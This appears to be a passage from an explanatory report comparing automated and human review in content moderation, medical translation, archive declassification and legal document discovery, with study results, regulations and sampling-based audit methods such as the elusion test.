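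The claimed savings of several billion dollars may be too high. Facebook had roughly 15,000 reviewers in 2023, who would cost $600 million a year if each worked 2,000 hours at $20 an hour. Even if managers, offices and contractors' profits doubled that, the total would be $1.2 billion. Savings of several billion would have to include other staff or much higher costs per reviewer. Lower costs would still be a strong incentive to use software for review, even if it were only as accurate as people.

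Public pressure has pushed platforms both toward and away from automatic enforcement. Meta cut back automatic enforcement in 2025 after complaints about wrongful removals, and then faced complaints about abuse. YouTube restored human review after its software deleted too much. This pressure works best for people who can make themselves heard, such as YouTube's creators, who could appeal and complain in public. Someone who has lost a small account in a language with few reviewers has much less influence.

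The law has had a less predictable effect, because it can require automation as well as restrain it. Meta says a few countries require it to restrict content automatically on a large scale. It restricted more than 84.6 million items on Facebook and Instagram under local laws in the second half of 2024. A year later the figure was about 27 million, mostly because automatic blocks in Indonesia had declined. Bluesky runs separate labelling services to satisfy the authorities in Germany, Turkey and Brazil, and these issued only 115 labels in total.

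The decisions Meta has reserved for people include appeals over disabled accounts, in which European law also requires human involvement. The law may have influenced that choice, or Meta may have judged these decisions too risky to automate. A legal duty has an advantage over a company's promise, because Meta can revise its plan whenever it likes, while a regulator can ask to see who decided an appeal.

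## Review of translations, archives and legal documents

In the worked example, a platform's reviewer spends 36 seconds on a post, and the service can usually restore a post it removed by mistake. Translators, archivists and lawyers handle fewer and longer items, and many of their mistakes cannot be undone. For example, a parent may give a child the wrong dose before anyone rereads the translated instructions, and an archive cannot take back an informant's name after releasing it.

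### Correcting machine translations

Translation software splits a document into segments, usually sentences. It reuses stored translations that people have already approved and drafts the rest by machine. A translator compares each draft with the original and corrects or accepts it, which is known as post-editing. Readers of the finished text often cannot check it against the original.

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared uncorrected machine translations with professional ones. Microsoft's Azure AI Translator and professional translators each translated 34 sets of discharge instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families into four languages. Other professional translators then scored 148 sections in each language without knowing which version came from the machine. The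 table shows how often they found an error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

| Language | Sections with a serious error, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions with a serious error, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

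One translation rendered a nasogastric feeding tube as a "test tube" in a reminder to check the tube's position before each feeding. Professional translators also made serious errors, so a hospital that sends everything to a translator still needs to check a sample of the translations.

In Spanish, the machine and professional translations had serious errors in the same share of sections. By the escalation rule, paying a professional to translate from scratch would bring no gain on average in Spanish, but would prevent most of the errors in Somali. The study did not test professionals who corrected a machine draft. They might do better than either the machine alone or a professional working from scratch, or they might trust a fluent draft too much because of automation bias.

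The hospital chose a dedicated translation system over a large language model partly because its staff feared a language model would invent text. Language models may do better, at least in common languages. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), Spanish-speaking doctors and medical interpreters judged 100 translations by Claude Sonnet and found them accurate. The review article *Beyond translation* cites research by Kong and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Google Translate got more than 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, GPT-4 got about 89% right and Google about 80%.

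The Chinese result looks far better than the one from Seattle partly because the two use different units of measurement. If a machine translates 90% of sentences correctly and its errors are unrelated, a section of four sentences has a 66% chance of being free of errors, and a leaflet of 16 sentences has only a 19% chance. Patients act on the whole leaflet, so accuracy per sentence makes a long document look safer than it is.

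### The US rule on medical translations

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A regulation under it, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation in any of three situations:

- the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care
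- accuracy is essential
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language

Discharge instructions will nearly always meet at least one of these conditions. The rule makes no exception for languages that machines translate well, so the Spanish results from Seattle would not exempt a hospital.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed the rule in 2022. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that HHS reviewed the research and found error rates too high for actual use in every study. The final version dates from May 2024 and was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation in October 2025, but according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the ruling covers only provisions on gender identity and the rest remains in force.

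The rule could still change, because the government's regulatory agenda of July 2026 lists a new proposal on Section 1557, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Trump administration releases the long overdue 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026). The group, which campaigns for abortion rights, expects changes to the language on sex discrimination, but HHS had not published the proposal's text.

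Other federal decisions have weakened the protection around the rule without changing its wording. In July 2025 the Justice Department encouraged federal agencies to save money with AI and machine translation, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. That guidance covers only the agencies. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* notes that it does not change the duties of organisations that receive federal funds.

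A year later HHS ended liability for unintended discriminatory effects under Title VI, an older civil rights law that also covers national origin. A patient whose hospital translates Somali much worse than Spanish would now find it harder to win a complaint based on that disparity alone. But the hospital still has a specific duty to have a translator review critical text, and a patient can complain to HHS if it doesn't.

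The regulation does not specify whether review must happen before the patient receives the text. In a letter, HHS asks for review "as soon as practicable", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*. That wording seems to allow a hospital to hand over an unreviewed draft in an emergency and correct it afterwards. Doing this for a routine discharge would defeat much of the purpose of review, because the family might follow a wrong instruction before the correction arrives. HHS also warns in the letter that an employee who merely claims to speak a language well does not meet the standard.

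### How much time a machine draft saves

Martikainen, Smolander and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Implementation Impacts in Social and Health Care*, studied four translators during their ordinary work at a public health and social services authority in Finland. The translators corrected GPT-4 drafts for about half the segments and translated the rest themselves. They worked 14% faster when correcting drafts, at 2.75 characters a second compared with 2.40.

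Individual results varied widely around the average. One translator became 2% slower with the drafts, while the others became 18%, 28% and 102% faster. The translator who slowed down produced 61% of the segments, so weighting each translator equally raises the average gain to 37%. With only four translators, neither average is a good forecast for another team.

Translators accepted 11% of the Swedish drafts and 16% of the English drafts without changes, and about half of all words needed an edit. The study does not give speeds for each language. The researchers discarded segments that took less than half a second per word, assuming these times were errors. This would exclude a good nine-word draft accepted in four seconds, so the real saving may be somewhat larger.

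At these speeds, and assuming six characters per word, a typical Seattle leaflet of 243 words would take about 10 minutes to translate from scratch and just under nine to correct. Yet Martos and colleagues report that hospitals commonly wait several days for a translation and get one within two hours only in exceptional cases. Most of that time must be spent ordering the work and waiting for a translator, so a faster draft helps little unless the hospital also shortens the queue.

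Of the 34 sets of instructions from Seattle, 27 consisted entirely of standard text. A hospital could save more by having professionals translate its templates once, check them carefully and reuse the translations, much as platforms reuse a decision about a known image. Translators would then have time for the free text that doctors write for individual patients.

### Finding the sentences that need correction

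A hospital could save more if software picked out the bad translations and only those went to a human reviewer. *Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 310 German radiology reports that the translation service DeepL had put into English. Eight radiologists rated and corrected the translations. About 65% of their ratings were good or excellent, and 11% were poor or unusable. In one error, DeepL translated *Mehrsklerosierung*, which means increased hardening of tissue, as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system.

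The researchers then tested several automatic methods on 30 reports that all eight radiologists had read. The methods included two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1, which judged each translation against the German. None reliably identified the reports that at least one radiologist had rated poor or unusable. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. With only 30 reports, the test could have missed a modest ability to identify these reports, but a modest ability would not justify releasing the unflagged reports without human review.

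Software did better at finding the parts of a report that needed attention. A model trained on the radiologists' corrections scored 0.73 at finding short passages that at least six of the eight had edited. This could help a translator decide where to look first, but someone would still have to find any mistakes in the other passages.

The radiologists barely agreed on the quality scores (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08). Their corrected texts were much more alike, and Seibold and colleagues conclude that corrections are the more reproducible measure. The texts were alike partly because all eight radiologists started from the same English draft and changed little of it. A correction is still more useful than a score, because it shows what is wrong and how to fix it.

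### Releasing archives

Most classified US records lose their classification automatically after 25 years, unless an agency has a reason to keep them secret, such as protecting an intelligence source or relations with another government. British departments normally transfer historical records to the National Archives by the time the records are 20 years old. Departments can keep sensitive material closed under exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, and an advisory council examines their reasons.

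Reviewers read each record for personal, diplomatic and security information. They then release it, black out passages or keep it closed, consulting any other agency whose information it contains. Some of these decisions follow simple rules. If an archive assumes that people live to 100, software can use a patient's date of birth to calculate how long to keep their medical record closed. Other decisions depend on what other records contain. For example, a note that "he told us again on Tuesday" becomes sensitive only when another document shows who "he" was.

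In a pilot from late 2022 to early 2023, the US State Department trained a model on its reviewers' past decisions about diplomatic cables from the 1990s. The department reported that the model matched human decisions more than 97% of the time and could save over 60% of reviewers' hours. People still reviewed the cables that the model could not classify confidently, and they also carried out quality checks.

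An archive should report wrongly released and wrongly withheld cables separately, because the agreement rate alone does not show whether the model is safe. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 cables should stay secret, and the model agrees with the reviewers on 97% of the total, leaving 3,000 in dispute. If the model wrongly released all 3,000, it would expose three-fifths of the sensitive cables. If it wrongly withheld them all, no secret would escape, though historians would lose access to those cables for a time.

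Agreement with past decisions is also a limited standard because what counts as sensitive can change. Reviewers may have released a name in 2020 that became sensitive when the person later entered government. A model trained on the old decisions would keep releasing the name until somebody supplied newer examples.

The time saved depends on how much human checking the archive keeps. If each cable takes five minutes, reading all 100,000 takes about 8,300 hours, and a 60% saving is about 5,000 hours. Reading a random 3,000 of the cables marked for release would take 250 hours. Even if reviewers found no sensitive cables in that sample, roughly 95 could remain among 95,000 released cables. An archive can use part of the time saved to have people read every cable in the riskiest groups, such as those that mention informants, and check only a random sample of the rest.

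The UK National Archives tested software made for legal document review and concluded in 2016 that such tools could help departments select digital records and review them for sensitivity, but not that they could replace the reviewers. Digital records are harder to select and review because departments keep large numbers of poorly organised emails, while paper files had their subject on the cover.

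Graham McDonald and colleagues at the University of Glasgow measured how such predictions affect reviewers. In an experiment published in 2020, participants looked for real sensitivities in government documents, with or without predictions from a simulated classifier. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on sensitive and harmless documents, was 70%. Seeing its predictions raised the reviewers' balanced accuracy by 38% in relative terms and their speed by 72%, so they spent about two-fifths less time on each document.

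Reviewers were faster when they agreed with the classifier. Those documents may have been easier, or reviewers may have read less carefully when they were inclined to accept the prediction. An archive could test these explanations by adding sensitive documents that the software has wrongly cleared to the review set and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Searching documents for a lawsuit

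Before a trial in the United States, each side must usually hand over relevant documents that the other side has requested. A company may have to search millions of emails. Its lawyers label a sample as relevant or not, software learns from the labels and ranks the remaining documents by likely relevance, and the lawyers review those near the top. They stop when few relevant documents turn up and leave the rest unreviewed. US courts have accepted this method since 2012.

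The lawyers must then show that the discarded pile does not contain too many relevant documents. They do this with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the pile and estimate how many relevant documents the search missed.

Suppose a company has 500,000 documents. Its lawyers find 45,000 relevant ones and discard 440,000 documents unread. They read a random 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 15 that are relevant, or 1%. That suggests about 4,400 missed documents in the whole pile, so

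recall = 45,000 ÷ (45,000 + 4,400) = 91%

Given sampling error, recall could plausibly be between 86% and 95%. The test takes 25 hours at one document a minute.

A low rate of missed documents does not guarantee high recall. If the lawyers had found only 4,400 relevant documents and the sample had given the same 1%, they would have missed as many as they found, and recall would be 50%. The opposing side should therefore ask for the estimated recall and the number of documents it is based on. The people reading the sample can also miss relevant documents. If they recognise only three in four, the sample contained 20 relevant documents rather than the 15 they found, and recall in the first example falls to 88%.

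An ordinary elusion test also doesn't measure human reviewers' mistakes on the documents they read. A 2018 court order in a US price-fixing case about chicken addressed this by calling for a sample of 3,000 documents: 2,000 that the software had excluded, 500 that reviewers had marked relevant and 500 that they had marked irrelevant. An expert on the case then judged each document without knowing which group it came from. A platform could use the same design to measure its software and its reviewers in one audit.

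### People, older software and language models

Lawyers can overestimate how many of the relevant documents their searches find. In a 1985 study, a legal team searched about 40,000 documents with keywords and believed it had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but it had found about 20%.

Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared manual review with software-assisted review in 2011, using results from a public research exercise. The assisted searches had an average recall of 77% and a precision of 85%, compared with 59% and 32% for manual review. The comparison somewhat favours software because they selected two of the strongest teams, but it still undermines the idea that reading every document is the safest method.

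With language models, a lawyer can start by writing instructions that explain what is relevant instead of labelling thousands of examples. Comparisons with human reviewers have come mostly from software companies and law firms that sell or use the tools, so their recall figures need independent confirmation. Many of these tests also treat the original reviewers' labels as correct, as the Zefr comparison did, so they can understate the model's accuracy.

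The elusion test works the same way for a language model, because it examines the discarded documents regardless of how the software chose them. If lawyers use the missed documents to improve the model's instructions, they need a fresh sample for the next test.

Privileged documents need a separate review. Legal privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks advice from a lawyer, and a company can withhold these even if they are relevant. Software can find lawyers' names and law firms' email addresses, but it is harder to decide whether a company's own lawyer was giving legal advice or commenting on a sales plan, and privilege may depend on the answer.

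High recall on relevant documents is not evidence that a model can recognise privileged ones. Sampling is also less reassuring for privilege than for relevance. If lawyers checked 3,000 of the 45,000 documents they planned to hand over and found nothing privileged, about 45 privileged documents could still remain, and one of them might set out the company's defence. Lawyers therefore usually read every document that a broad search for legal names and terms finds, and sample only the others.

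A US federal judge can limit the damage from disclosing a privileged document by ordering, under Rule 502(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, that disclosure in the case does not waive privilege. The company that disclosed the document can then demand it back and keep it out of evidence, although the other side's lawyers may already have read it.

### What carries over from moderation

The table sets the four kinds of work side by side. The times are rough and vary with the material.

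| Work | A costly error | Time per item | Who reviews | Who can contest the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform moderation | A threat stays up, or a user loses an account | 36 seconds in the worked example | General reviewers, with specialists for hard cases | Users whose posts the platform restricted |
| Medical translation | A patient follows a wrong instruction | About 9 minutes for a short leaflet | Qualified translators, ideally with medical knowledge | The patient, who may be unable to see the error |
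| Archives | A release exposes a source or a private life | Minutes for a cable, longer for a file | Officials who know the subject, often retired diplomats | People refused a record, but nobody can undo a release |
| Litigation | The other side reads privileged advice, or evidence stays hidden | About a minute for an email | Lawyers | The opposing side, before a judge |

Random checks of what the software let through transfer best between fields. The elusion test is the same audit that a platform needs to find missed violations, and an archive can apply it to cables marked for release. Separate error rates for each language matter at least as much in translation as in moderation, because the Seattle average would hide the difference between Spanish and Somali. In all four fields, there is also a risk that the model and the reviewers make the same mistakes, especially where the model learns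 from earlier reviewers' decisions.

Outside content moderation, appeals are much less useful for detecting errors. A user can see that a post has disappeared, but a patient who reads only Somali has no reason to suspect that a translation is missing a sentence. In archives, requesters can challenge a refusal, so complaints reveal excessive secrecy but hardly ever a careless release. An archive that judged its software by complaints would be pushed towards releasing more, without learning about the harm this caused. In litigation, the other side can challenge the search but cannot see the documents it excluded, so the parties often negotiate in advance how the search will be tested.

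Acting first and correcting later also works poorly here. A platform can hide a post for ten minutes while someone reviews it, with little harm. An archive can similarly keep a record closed until a person has read it. A hospital can't safely withhold translated instructions until they are reviewed, because a patient who goes home without instructions they can read is also at risk. For an urgent patient, it may have to provide an interpreter's spoken explanation and send the reviewed text later.

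Under the escalation rule, the price of a review hardly matters when an error costs thousands of dollars. At $40 an hour, nine minutes of a translator's time costs $6, so a hospital would gain more from a translator who knows medicine than from a cheaper one. The price matters more for a platform with 12,670 flagged posts a day.

When an organisation handles few documents, people can review all of them, but its software is hard to test. A clinic that issues 20 Somali leaflets a month would need more than three years to collect the 750 items that a platform can sample from one day's removals. By then the clinic would probably have changed its translation software, so it should keep having a translator review every Somali leaflet and use other hospitals' results to choose its drafting software.
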